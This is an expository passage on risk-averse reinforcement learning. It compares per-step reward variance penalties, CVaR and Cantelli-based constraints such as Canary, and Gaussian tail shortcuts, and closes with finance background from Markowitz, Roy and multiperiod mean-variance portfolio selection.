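All these algorithms use the square of a whole run's return. If a run has 1,000 steps with rewards of around 1, that square is around a million, and it multiplies the gradient terms of every action in the run, including those that had nothing to do with the risk. This makes the gradient estimates very noisy. Some researchers have therefore replaced variance with the Gini deviation, which avoids squares. Others have kept variance but applied it to single rewards.

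Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, introduced the second approach for discounted tasks. Let R be the reward at a step drawn at random according to the state-action frequencies x(s, a), in which later steps count for less. Its mean is m = (1 − γ)J. Its variance,

ν² = E[(R − m)²]

is the per-step reward variance, which they call reward volatility. They maximise m − kν².

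The variance of the per-step reward R is easier to optimise than the variance of the cumulative reward because both E[R] and E[R²] are weighted sums of the state-action frequencies. It doesn't matter which rewards occur together in a run, so the agent doesn't need to remember what it has earned so far. Bisi and colleagues also prefer this measure for its own sake in some settings. For example, an investment bank has to monitor the risk of its positions every day, so a fund whose value swings widely during the year is risky even if it recovers by the end.

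The per-step variance also limits the variance of the return:

V ≤ ν² / (1 − γ)²

The proof uses the fact that the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Since (1 − γ)W is a weighted average of the rewards in a run, taking expectations gives (1 − γ)²E[W²] ≤ E[R²]. Subtracting m², which equals (1 − γ)²J², from both sides gives (1 − γ)²V ≤ ν².

### What the substitute measures

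The inequality can be exact or extremely loose, depending on how the rewards in a run are related. The table compares three reward sequences, first discounted with γ = 0.9 and then summed without discounting over 100 steps.

| Rewards | Per-step variance | Upper limit on V, γ = 0.9 | True V, γ = 0.9 | Variance of a 100-step sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 in strict alternation | about 1 | about 100 | 0 | 0 |
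| 0 or 1, with a new coin toss at every step | 0.25 | 25 | 1.32 | 25 |
| 0 at every step or 1 at every step, decided by one coin toss | 0.25 | 25 | 25 | 2,500 |

The alternating rewards have the highest per-step variance, but their sum is certain. An agent that penalises per-step variance would accept a lower mean to avoid them. That makes sense for a trader who must report daily results, but not for someone who cares only about the total.

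The two coin-toss sequences have the same per-step variance, so the agent treats them as equally risky. But over T steps, the variance of the total reward is T²/4 when one toss decides every reward, compared with T/4 when each step has its own toss. Over 100 steps, the first variance is 100 times the second. Many real dangers resemble the single toss, such as when a robot damages a wheel early on and then performs badly for the rest of the run.

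The inequality lets a designer guarantee V ≤ v by requiring ν² ≤ (1 − γ)²v, but this limit may be far too strict. With γ = 0.99 and v = 100, the per-step variance must be at most 0.01. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, the variance of the return is then at most about 0.5, which is only 0.5% of what the designer was willing to accept. A penalty on ν² with a fixed weight doesn't enforce any particular limit.

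### The trading experiments

Bisi and colleagues developed two algorithms for their objective. The simpler one is an ordinary policy gradient with the reward r − k(r − m)². An unbiased estimate would require three separate sets of runs, two for the mean and one for the rewards. The algorithm uses a single set instead. This introduces a bias equal to the variance of the estimated mean, which shrinks as the agent collects more data.

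The second algorithm, TRVO, takes small steps and scores new policies with a surrogate, like CPO. It subtracts a penalty for the difference between the old and new policies:

true score ≥ estimated score − 2εγD / (1 − γ)

Here D is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies in any state, and ε measures the largest expected advantage. If the right-hand side is higher than the old policy's score, the new policy must be better. In theory, m − kν² therefore never falls from one update to the next. The practical version uses approximations that remove this guarantee.

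In their first experiment, Bisi and colleagues varied k in a version of the investment problem from Tamar and colleagues and plotted the mean against each kind of variance. The simpler algorithm reduced per-step variance more than the older method did, and the two had almost identical trade-offs between mean and return variance.

The second experiment used daily prices of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from the 1980s to 2019. Each run lasted 50 days. The agent saw the last ten daily price changes and its own position. It could buy, sell or hold no position, and paid a fee each time it changed position. The experiment compared TRVO with an agent trained on rewards transformed by an exponential utility function, a simple way to make an ordinary algorithm avoid risk. TRVO achieved a better combination of mean and per-step variance across the whole range, and the exponential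 version became unstable at high risk aversion. Bisi and colleagues left tests on market data unlike the training data to future work.

### Reusing ordinary algorithms

The reward r − k(r − m)² has a drawback: m depends on the policy, so the reward changes whenever the policy does, and standard algorithms assume a fixed reward. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by applying the same identity as Liu and colleagues, this time to m². Their method alternates between two steps:

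1. Set y to the current policy's mean reward per step.
2. Find the policy with the highest mean return when each reward r is replaced by r − kr² + 2kyr.

Apart from a constant, the modified reward is r − k(r − y)², which penalizes rewards far from y. Since y stays fixed during the second step, any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can carry out that step, including those that learn from recorded data. Assuming the second step finds the best policy exactly, Zhang and colleagues prove that the value of m − kν² never falls from one round to the next and that it converges.

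They combined the method with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, and tested it on eight simulated robot tasks with random noise added to every action. In practice, y was an average of recent rewards, and each round made only one small improvement to the policy, so the conditions of the proof did not hold. The table shows how the total reward over 100 test runs changed compared with ordinary TD3, for k = 1.

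| Task | Change in mean | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −3% | −71% |
| Swimmer | −2% | −53% |
| Double pendulum | +1% | −41% |
| HalfCheetah | −44% | −98% |
| Ant | −53% | −96% |
| Walker2d | −55% | −88% |
| Single pendulum | 0% | 0% |
| Reacher | −1% | 0% |

These figures are for the variance of the total reward, so reducing per-step variance made whole runs more consistent in six of the eight tasks. In three of those six, the robot also lost about half its reward. Halving the reward at every step would by itself cut the variance by 75%, so some of the variance reduction in those three tasks simply reflects the lower reward. Such scaling would not change the ratio of mean to standard deviation, which more than doubled for Ant but rose by only 30% for Walker2d.

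The choice of learning algorithm also mattered. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of TRVO, which has the same per-step objective. Its total reward varied more than that of ordinary TD3 in four tasks, and on the double pendulum the variance was more than four times as high. Researchers therefore still need to measure the variance of the total reward, even when the per-step objective is lower.

The methods that penalise the variance of the whole return mostly failed to learn these tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested the methods of Tamar, of Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh, and of Liu, and only Liu's learned a reasonable policy, in one task. Zhang's team added parallel simulations to stabilise the methods and searched widely for good settings, but the methods were not designed for neural networks.

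### Getting stuck at the wrong mean

*A unified algorithm framework for mean-variance optimization in discounted Markov decision processes* (Ma, Ma and Xia, 2022) places these per-step methods in a common framework based on a pseudo mean, like the one in Xia and Yu's algorithm. An inner level solves an ordinary MDP with the pseudo mean fixed at a guess y, and an outer level searches for the best y. The framework covers both discounted and long-run average rewards, because the average case is the limit of the discounted case as γ approaches 1. Different inner-level algorithms lead to different methods. Ma and colleagues use value iteration and prove that their method converges to a local optimum.

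A local optimum can be very poor, even in a trivial task. Suppose there is one state and two actions, where the first always gives a reward of 0 and the second always gives 1. Always taking the second action is best, since it has a higher mean and no variance. But if k = 2 and the initial policy always takes the first action, y is 0. The modified reward is then 0 for the first action and 1 − 2 = −1 for the second, so the agent stays with the first action forever because the penalty for deviating from y outweighs the higher reward. It learns to take the second action only if its initial policy has a mean reward above 0.25.

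Ma and colleagues show that, in general, the method can't reach the best policy in the next round if the possible gain in m − kν² is at most k times the squared distance between the two means. In this example, the possible gain is 1 and k times the squared distance is 2, so the method can't reach the best policy in the next round. Strong risk aversion therefore makes the result depend more on the starting policy. As with Xia and Yu's algorithm, trying several first guesses can help, and a first guess of 0.5 is enough here.

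### A penalty at every step

A recent algorithm aims at the variance of the return again but tries to avoid the extra machinery. In September 2026, Panda and colleagues proposed replacing the variance network either with the spread between copies of the value estimates, as described earlier, or with random scaling, which measures how far the agent's value estimates have moved around their own running average during training. Both produce a number σ̂(s, a) for each state and action, which the algorithm caps at a maximum. It then learns a value U(s, a) by moving it towards

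r + γ × max over a′ of [U(s′, a′) − kσ̂(s′, a′)]

The stated objective is J − kV, but this update doesn't maximise it, even if σ̂ is exactly the variance of the return. The agent subtracts a penalty at every step, and each penalty carries over into the values of earlier states. Following the update through a whole run gives a starting score of

E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ − kσ̂ₜ)]

where σ̂ₜ is the estimate at step t. The objective subtracts the variance once, from the starting state, while the algorithm subtracts a discounted sum of the variances that remain at every step. If σ̂ is constant, the total penalty is 1/(1 − γ) times too large, or 100 times with γ = 0.99.

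A smaller k would not correct this overcounting, because its size depends on when the reward arrives. Suppose that only one reward in the run is random. If it is the first reward, the agent counts its variance once. If it comes 50 steps later and γ = 0.99, the agent counts its variance about 66 times, because every state on the way there also includes it. The algorithm therefore exaggerates distant risks relative to immediate ones, whatever the value of k.

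Panda and colleagues prove that the version for small tasks converges to a unique set of values if they treat σ̂ as fixed and bounded. For the version with an adjustable policy, they prove that it converges to stationary points of the objective that σ̂ defines. They acknowledge that these points generally differ from the stationary points for the true variance.

The algorithm still reduced variance in tests. In a 12-by-12 grid, the agent could cross an area where rewards were random but no worse on average, or walk around it. With random scaling and k = 0.1, it learned to avoid the area, and the variance of its return fell by 83%, from about 3,000 to about 500, with a similar mean. In a version with continuous positions, variance fell by 40–50%.

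They also simulated a production line for superconducting wire, using a model fitted to 58,240 sensor measurements from a real factory. They added the random noise themselves and made it stronger near the limits of the heater settings and after abrupt changes. The table shows the results with random scaling over 400 test runs for each value of k.

| k | Mean return | Standard deviation of return | Average of the worst tenth of runs |
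|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.84 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 57.95 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 57.03 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

At k = 0.01, the standard deviation of the return was 63% lower than without a penalty, and the mean was 4% lower. The current the wire could carry, the main measure of its quality, was 6% lower on average but varied 74% less toward the end of the run.

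If an agent exactly maximised J − kV, raising k could never increase the variance. But here the standard deviation rises from 2.52 to 4.16 when k goes from 0.1 to 1. Panda and colleagues attribute this to a penalty so strong that the agent settles on nearly constant actions, whose results are steady from step to step but less consistent over a whole run. The version with several copies was even less reliable. It raised the standard deviation from 4.48 to 5.55 at k = 0.01, and a 44% reduction required k = 0.1.

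## Can limits on mean and variance cap the probability of a disaster?

A designer worried about disasters usually wants to limit their probability, for example by requiring that the cumulative cost exceed 100 in no more than 2% of runs. Caps on the mean and variance together limit the probability of a high cost, whatever the shape of the cost distribution. A cap on variance alone doesn't, because a policy with a cumulative cost of 200 in every run has a variance of zero.

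### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Let C be the cumulative cost of a run and ε the permitted probability of disaster. The value-at-risk, VaR, is the smallest level that C exceeds with probability at most ε. Requiring VaR ≤ ℓ is therefore the same as requiring P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε. The conditional value-at-risk, CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction ε of runs. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that

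CVaR = min over η of (η + E[max(0, C − η)] / ε)

and that the VaR is one of the values of η that achieve the minimum. An algorithm can therefore estimate both by ordinary minimisation.

Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90% of runs and 100 in the other 10%. Its mean cost is 10 and its CVaR at ε = 10% is 100. Its VaR at 10% is 0, because only 10% of runs have a cost above 0, and it would still be 0 if each bad run had a cost of a million. CVaR is never smaller than VaR, so a policy with a CVaR of at most ℓ also meets the limit on the probability of exceeding ℓ.

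A limit on the mean doesn't even ensure that most runs stay within it. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-step task in which the agent can either move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, for a reward and cost of 0. If it moves with probability 0.9 at each step, its mean cost is 1.8, which is within a limit of 1.95. But it moves twice in 81% of runs, and the total cost of those runs is 2, which exceeds the limit.

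A much stricter limit on the mean can cap the probability of a disaster. If costs are never negative, the probability that C reaches ℓ is at most the mean divided by ℓ, so keeping the mean at or below 2% of ℓ keeps that probability at or below 2%. Like the limit on the expected number of unsafe steps, this can exclude policies that are safe enough. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) shows that, in long runs, limiting the mean number of unsafe steps instead of the probability of any unsafe step reduces reward by at most about λε, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier on the fraction of time the agent is safe. The paper also derives a gradient for the probability itself, so standard policy gradient algorithms can limit it directly.

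### Cantelli's inequality

Let μ be the mean of C and σ its standard deviation. For any positive distance x, Cantelli's inequality states that

P(C ≥ μ + x) ≤ σ² / (σ² + x²)

To prove it, we choose any number u ≥ 0. Whenever C is at least μ + x, the square (C − μ + u)² is at least (x + u)². Squares are never negative, so the average of this square is at least (x + u)² times the probability that C ≥ μ + x. That average equals σ² + u², because C − μ averages zero. The probability is therefore at most (σ² + u²)/(x + u)². Setting u = σ²/x minimizes this bound and gives the inequality.

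If we set x to ℓ − μ and require the right-hand side to be at most ε, we get the Cantelli constraint:

μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ

For ε = 0.02, the square root is √49 = 7, so the mean must lie at least 7 standard deviations below the limit. With a limit of 100 and a mean of 30, the standard deviation can be at most 10. If the designer knew that the costs had a Gaussian distribution, 2.05 standard deviations would be enough, and σ could be as high as 34. The gap widens as the permitted probability falls:

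| Permitted probability | Standard deviations needed, any distribution | Standard deviations needed, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1.28 |
| 2% | 7 | 2.05 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 2.33 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 3.09 |

A designer who knows only the mean and variance can't safely use a smaller multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose a policy has a loss of 37 in one run out of 37 and no loss in the others. Its mean loss is 1 and the standard deviation is 6, so a limit just below 37 is almost 6 standard deviations above the mean. The loss still exceeds that limit in 2.7% of runs.

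The constraint also limits the average cost of the worst runs. Tangri and Calliess point out that the constraint's left-hand side equals the highest CVaR that any distribution with the same mean and variance can have. A policy that meets the constraint at 2% therefore has an average cost of at most ℓ in its worst 2% of runs. Roy's safety-first rule in finance is based on similar reasoning.

The inequality, applied to the other tail, shows that for ε = 0.02 a policy certainly breaks the limit if its mean is more than σ/7 above ℓ. If the mean lies between ℓ − 7σ and ℓ + σ/7, the mean and variance alone don't determine whether the policy is safe.

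### How Canary enforces the constraint

Canary, Tangri and Calliess's extension of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), enforces the Cantelli constraint in squared form:

B = (1/ε − 1)σ² − (ℓ − μ)² ≤ 0, with μ ≤ ℓ

The separate condition on the mean is necessary because (ℓ − μ)² is also large when the mean is far above the limit.

CPO can only handle quantities that are sums over the steps of a run, and the square of the total cost isn't written as one. Canary therefore splits it up. If cₜ is the cost at step t and yₜ is the cost accumulated before it, then without discounting

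C² = Σ (cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ)

The term for each step is called its augmented cost. For costs of 1, 2 and 3, the augmented costs are 1, 8 and 27, which add up to 6² = 36. A cost of 3 has an augmented cost of 9 at the start of a run but 27 after an accumulated cost of 3, so the agent has more reason to avoid further costs in runs that have already accumulated high costs. To predict augmented costs, the agent needs an augmented state that includes the accumulated cost yₜ and, if costs are discounted, the current discount.

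This handles the second moment but not the squared mean, which can't be expressed as a per-step cost. Canary estimates the new policy's mean with CPO's surrogate and squares the result. It then searches the trust region for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that meet the estimated limits on B and on the mean.

Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets both limits. If none has an estimated mean within ℓ, Canary takes the step that lowers the mean most. If some policies meet the mean limit but none also meets the limit on B, Canary minimises B while keeping the estimated mean within ℓ. These recovery steps move the policy towards safety but don't guarantee that the next policy meets the probability limit.

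As with CPO, a normal update can still break the constraint, but Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on the excess:

B ≤ K × [(1/ε − 1)a₂ + 2ℓa₁ + (2a₁/ε)(|μ| + a₁/(1 − γ))]

Here μ is the old policy's mean cost, γ is the discount factor for costs, and a₁ and a₂ are the largest absolute expected advantages for cost and augmented cost. K is √(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)², the same factor that makes CPO's bound loose, and a limit of 2% multiplies a₂ by a further factor of 49. Like CPO's bound, this one leaves out estimation errors. Because K grows without limit as γ approaches 1, the bound gives no guarantee for the experiments with Canary, which did not discount costs.

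### Stable estimates at small probabilities

The practical case for Canary depends more on how it uses data. The most direct way to limit P(C > ℓ) is to give each run a cost of 1 if C exceeds ℓ and 0 otherwise. But if only one run in a thousand exceeds the limit, a batch of 1,000 runs contains about one informative example. CVaR has a similar problem because its estimate depends on the worst fraction ε of runs, which is 20 runs out of 1,000 at ε = 2% and one at ε = 0.1%.

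The Cantelli constraint uses the mean and second moment, and every run with a nonzero cost contributes to both. Tangri and Calliess compare the methods by relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. For N runs, it is roughly proportional to

- 1/(pN) for the indicator, where p is the probability of exceeding ℓ
- 1/(εN) for CVaR
- 1/(fN) for Cantelli, where f is the probability that a run has any cost at all.

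As the limit becomes stricter, p and ε shrink but f doesn't. These rates apply to both the constraint values and their gradients. If costs have a fixed maximum, the CVaR value can remain easy to estimate, but its gradient still becomes noisier.

The advantage requires a cost that occurs in nearly every run, such as energy use. If the only cost is a rare collision, f is as small as the probability of a collision, and the Cantelli bound has no more useful data than the other methods.

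Even with dense costs, the proof assumes that a few extreme runs don't dominate the moments. If they do, Canary can classify an unsafe policy as safe when a batch happens to contain no disaster, as can the indicator and CVaR methods.

### The experiments with Canary

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks, with a permitted probability of 2% and 30 training runs per method. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward and is penalized for the energy it uses, with a limit of 150. In PointGoal, a robot heads for a target while avoiding hazards, with a limit of 100. In IcyLake, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid and receives a penalty of 1 for each visit to an icy tile, with a limit of 5.5.

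The table compares Canary with PPO, a standard algorithm with no safety limit, and with three constrained methods: CPO with an indicator cost; CPPO, which puts a Lagrange multiplier on CVaR; and CVaR-CPO, which combines CVaR with a trust region. For the second half of training, it shows how often each method exceeded the cost limit and its average reward.

| Method | EcoAnt: violations | EcoAnt: reward | PointGoal: violations | PointGoal: reward | IcyLake: violations | IcyLake: reward |
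|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 69.4% | 1,321 | 51.2% | 69.0 | 30.8% | 1.00 |
| CPO | 3.0% | 203 | 6.0% | 12.1 | 4.1% | 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8% | 48 | 4.5% | 7.3 | 35.4% | 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 123 | 1.5% | 6.4 | 2.0% | 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2% | 81 | 1.1% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 0.67 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate in every task, and its rate fluctuated least. The rate stayed within 2% in all 30 training runs on EcoAnt and in 26 of 30 on each of the other tasks. CVaR-CPO's rate stayed within 2% in no runs on EcoAnt, 26 on PointGoal and 16 on IcyLake. The researchers tuned settings by search only for CPPO, so tuning did not favour Canary.

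Canary gave up a lot of reward for this safety. On EcoAnt, it earned 60% less than CPO. CPO broke the limit, so its reward doesn't show what a compliant policy could earn, but Canary was also more cautious than it had to be, with a violation rate a tenth of what the limit allowed. The comparison is fairer on PointGoal, where CVaR-CPO stayed within the limit as often as Canary did. There, Canary earned 4.0 and CVaR-CPO earned 6.4.

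Part of this conservatism comes from the inequality, which protects against cost distributions much worse than the actual ones. In a separate test on IcyLake, with 500 training runs and several permitted probabilities, actual violation rates settled at a quarter to a half of the permitted level. A designer could loosen the setting and test the result, but the inequality would then no longer guarantee the original limit.

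On EcoAnt and PointGoal, however, every training run ended without satisfying Canary's own constraint. The cost limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, not the required 7. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees violation rates of at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The observed rates were below 2% because the costs in these tasks didn't follow the worst-case distribution, but a designer can't count on that in other tasks.

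### The Gaussian shortcut

A designer can avoid much of this conservatism by assuming that costs are Gaussian. Yang and colleagues use this assumption in WCSAC, an algorithm that learns the mean and variance of the future cost with two neural networks and calculates

CVaR = μ + σφ(z)/ε

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and z is the point that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability ε. For ε = 2%, this is μ + 2.42σ, compared with μ + 7σ under Cantelli. A Lagrange multiplier then keeps this CVaR below the limit.

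The shortcut can work well. On a simple navigation task with a cost limit of 15, an ordinary Lagrangian method had a mean cost of 14.3, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 141.8. When WCSAC was set to control the worst tenth, the average cost of those runs fell to 14.3. The mean cost over all runs fell to 1.4, and the return fell from 0.27 to −0.43.

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) also uses a Gaussian because its CVaR is quick to calculate, and argues that the thin tail does little harm when the worst loss is a collision with a fixed penalty. But a limited loss can still have a distribution that is far from Gaussian. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a game about spies who leave traces on their missions. When every spy completes 100 missions, the total cost is nearly Gaussian because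 it is the sum of many independent amounts, and WCSAC kept the CVaR within its limit. In a second version of the game, spies who learn too little retire after five missions, so the distribution of costs has two peaks. The Gaussian version of WCSAC then exceeded its CVaR limit for the worst tenth of runs, while a version that learned the quantiles of the distribution met it.

Without running WCSAC, Tangri and Calliess calculated the violation rates that a Gaussian model would predict from the means and variances of Canary's policies. On EcoAnt, the predicted rate was around one in a billion, and the actual rate was about two million times higher. On PointGoal, the predicted rate was around one in ten million, and the actual rate was about 30,000 times higher.

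These figures come from far out in the tail, where the Gaussian assumption is least reliable and the disasters that matter most occur. The error is smaller at less extreme limits. If a designer places the mean 2.05 standard deviations below the limit, a Gaussian model predicts violations in 2% of runs, while the true rate is at most 19% by Cantelli's inequality. At 6 standard deviations, the Gaussian model predicts one violation in a billion runs, but the true rate could be as high as 2.7%.

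*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) instead assumes that the tail follows a generalised Pareto distribution, a family that includes heavy tails. It uses this assumption to derive a bound on the violation probability from a CVaR limit. Its main benchmark results are average costs, as Tetteh and Fleming note, so they don't test the tail directly.

### When no method controls the tail

A better constraint doesn't help if the agent can't find a policy that satisfies it. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint on PointGoal1, a navigation task with many hazards and a cost limit of 25. One adjusted the Lagrange multiplier according to either the CVaR of recent runs or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. Another used 32 learned quantiles of the future cost for each state and action. With all four, stronger penalties pushed the return towards zero, while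 the average cost of the worst tenth of runs stayed above about 130.

The results were much better when simulated robots had to run without breaking a speed limit. An algorithm that combined a CVaR penalty with optimistic exploration kept the worst tenth within the limit in every training run on three of four such tasks. On two tasks, the researchers also removed one component at a time, and the algorithm stayed safe each time. In a smaller comparison, simply lowering the limit on the mean also produced safe policies.

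Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when runs that are both safe and successful are common. Their algorithm was safe in every test run on one of the running tasks, with a high return, but in only 7% of runs on a button-pressing navigation task. This evidence is only correlational, because every success was on a running task and every failure was on a navigation task. When they varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each setting, the worst tenth of runs averaged 41 with one hazard and 397 with sixteen, so even the easiest version exceeded the limit of 25. Tangri and Calliess set a limit of 100 in their version of the task so that Canary's constraint would be achievable.

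## What does knowledge from finance add?

### One choice of portfolio

Markowitz's 1952 paper *Portfolio Selection* judges a portfolio by the mean and variance of its investment return. If an investor puts a share p of the money in asset A and the rest in asset B, then

mean = p·m_A + (1 − p)·m_B

variance = p²σ_A² + (1 − p)²σ_B² + 2p(1 − p)c

where m is an asset's expected investment return, σ is its standard deviation and c is the covariance of the two assets. The covariance is positive if the assets tend to do well in the same years and negative if one tends to do well when the other does badly.

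Suppose A has an expected return of 8% a year with a standard deviation of 20%, B has 4% and 10%, and their returns are uncorrelated.

| Share in A | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| 100% | 8.0% | 20.0% |

Moving a fifth of the money from the safer asset to the riskier one raises the mean and lowers the risk. The mean-variance frontier therefore contains only portfolios with at least 20% in A. The size of this benefit depends on the covariance. With a correlation of −0.5, the standard deviation at 20% would be 6.9%. With a correlation of 1, it would be 12%, and diversifying would not reduce risk.

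The variance of an agent's cumulative reward also includes the covariances between rewards at different steps. Unlike Markowitz's investor, who chooses the whole portfolio at once, the agent can choose later actions after seeing earlier rewards.

Ma and colleagues attribute the popularity of mean-variance theory to its simplicity and to how well it stands in for other rules for limiting risk. One of those rules also dates from 1952. A. D. Roy proposed that an investor name a floor d and choose the portfolio least likely to fall below it. If returns are Gaussian, this portfolio has the highest value of

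(mean − d) / (standard deviation)

An investor who knows only the mean and variance can use Cantelli's inequality to bound the probability of a shortfall. If some portfolio has a mean above the floor, minimizing this bound leads to the same choice, because the bound shrinks as this ratio grows.

With a floor of −5%, the ratio is 0.65 for A alone, 0.90 for B alone and 1.11 for the best mixture, which has 27% in A. Under a Gaussian distribution, the probabilities of falling below the floor are 26%, 18% and 13%, respectively. Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the mixture's probability is at most 45%.

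Roy's rule is attractive to the designer of a learning agent because a floor is in the same units as the reward, unlike a variance cap or a penalty weight. But raising the floor to 2% raises the best share in A from 27% to 43%, so a more demanding floor leads to more variance. If every available mean is below the floor, the Gaussian version of the rule can even favour a policy for its high variance, since only a lucky run can reach the floor.

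When d is the interest rate on cash, Roy's ratio is the Sharpe ratio, the usual measure of investment return per unit of risk.

### From one period to many

An investor who can rebalance faces an MDP whose state includes current wealth, but planning backwards can't minimise the variance of final wealth. According to *A Geometric Approach to Multiperiod Mean Variance Optimization*, researchers reported enormous difficulties with this problem in 1971. Li and Ng (2000) solved it exactly in *Optimal Dynamic Portfolio Selection*, using a method called embedding.

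Let W be final wealth, and let J\* and Q\* be its mean and second moment under the plan with the best penalised score J − kV. Since V = Q − J², that score is J − kQ + kJ². For any other plan, with mean J and second moment Q,

(J − kQ + kJ²) − (J\* − kQ\* + kJ\*²) = (bJ − kQ) − (bJ\* − kQ\*) + k(J − J\*)²

where b = 1 + 2kJ\*. The left side can't be positive, because the starred plan has the best score. The last term on the right can't be negative. It follows that bJ − kQ is never larger than bJ\* − kQ\*, so the best plan also maximises

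E[bW − kW²]

This is a single expectation, which the investor can maximise by planning backwards. The value of b depends on the unknown J\*, so the investor can solve the problem for every b and keep the solutions whose mean satisfies b = 1 + 2kJ. If there are several, the investor picks the one with the best penalised score.

Completing the square shows what such a plan does. Maximising E[bW − kW²] is the same as minimising E[(W − τ)²], with the target

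τ = b/(2k) = J\* + 1/(2k)

The investor aims for a fixed amount somewhat above the mean and considers overshooting it just as bad as falling short. The variable that Liu and colleagues update alongside the policy tracks this target, and Xia and Yu's pseudo mean equals the target minus 1/(2k).

Xia and Yu object that Li and Ng's approach depends heavily on the portfolio model and hardly applies elsewhere. The argument above holds for any task, but the explicit solution needs next period's wealth to be linear in the amounts invested and the objective to be quadratic. The best holdings are then linear in wealth and have a formula for every b. A general MDP has no such formula, so Xia and Yu's algorithm has to search for the right pseudo mean.

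### Keeping to the plan

Zhou and Li extended the solution to continuous trading in 2000. Suppose there is one stock, with expected return μ a year, volatility σ (the standard deviation over a year) and Sharpe ratio ρ = (μ − r)/σ, where r is the interest rate. If x is current wealth, discounted at the interest rate, the best amount to hold in the stock is

(ρ/σ)(τ − x)

For example, an investor has $100, the interest rate is zero, and a stock has μ = 10% and σ = 20%, so ρ = 0.5. To reach a mean wealth of $110 after a year with as little variance as possible, the investor sets τ to about $145 and starts with 2.5 × $45, or about $113, in the stock, borrowing $13. Halfway through the year, the investor holds $138 in the stock if wealth has fallen to $90, but only $63 if it has risen to $120.

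This plan also maximises J − kV with k ≈ 0.0142. An investor who started in the middle of the year with the same k would want about $100 in the stock, whatever had happened before. After a loss, the original plan therefore involves more risk than the investor now wants to take. This time inconsistency follows from the failure of Bellman's principle.

Researchers in finance have responded in two main ways. One is commitment, where the investor works out the best plan at the start and follows it regardless. The other, which Basak and Chabakauri developed for portfolios in 2010, is an equilibrium plan, which the investor would not want to change at any moment, given that they will follow it afterwards. If k and the market's parameters are constant, an investor following the equilibrium plan holds a constant amount of stock. Björk, Murgoci and Zhou objected in 2014 that this is unrealistic, because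 a rich and a poor investor would hold the same amount. They made risk aversion inversely proportional to wealth, which makes the amount of stock held proportional to wealth.

The table compares the two kinds of plan in the example, with k for the equilibrium plan chosen to give the same mean.

| | Committed plan | Equilibrium plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mean final wealth | $110 | $110 |
| Standard deviation | $18.8 | $20.0 |
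| Stock held after a fall to $90 | $138 | $100 |
| Upper limit on final wealth | $145 | none |
| Probability of losing more than half | 1.3% | 0.13% |

Commitment lowers the variance by 12% but makes losing more than half the money about nine times as likely. It lowers the variance by cutting off the best outcomes and by taking more risk after losses, which usually recovers the money but occasionally makes the losses much larger.

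A learning agent that commits to a plan must keep track of its target and the reward it has collected throughout the run, and its designer must not let it replan halfway. A supervisor who looks at the agent only after a bad start may see it take risks that seem unjustified, even though they are part of the plan with the least variance over the whole run.

An agent with an equilibrium plan can safely replan at any time, but it gets a lower mean reward or a higher variance than an agent that commits to its plan. In the two-stage task with a variance cap of zero, the committed plan reaches a mean reward of 1. An equilibrium agent predicts that it would take the second reward even after a lucky start, so it has to end the run immediately and gets a mean reward of 0.

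### What an investor knows before learning starts

*Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (Wang and Zhou, 2019) brought the committed plan into reinforcement learning, and *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Jia and Zhou, 2024) developed it for many stocks. Both papers' algorithms rely on facts about investing that a general-purpose learner would have to discover.

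One thing known from finance is how wealth changes. Over a short period, the gain on each stock is the amount held times the stock's return, minus the interest the money would have earned. If the investor is too small to move prices, the recorded prices also show what any other portfolio would have earned. Huang and colleagues conclude that such an investor does not need to explore to gather information. Their algorithm still randomises during training, because its method for estimating gradients requires it, but it does so without making real trades. The investor then trades with the average of the learned policy, which has the same mean final wealth as the randomised version and no more variance.

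This removes the danger of exploration, one of the main problems in safe reinforcement learning, but only because the investor's actions don't affect the market. A recording of a robot's movements doesn't show what would have happened if the robot had turned left. Large investors have the same problem, since their trades change the prices.

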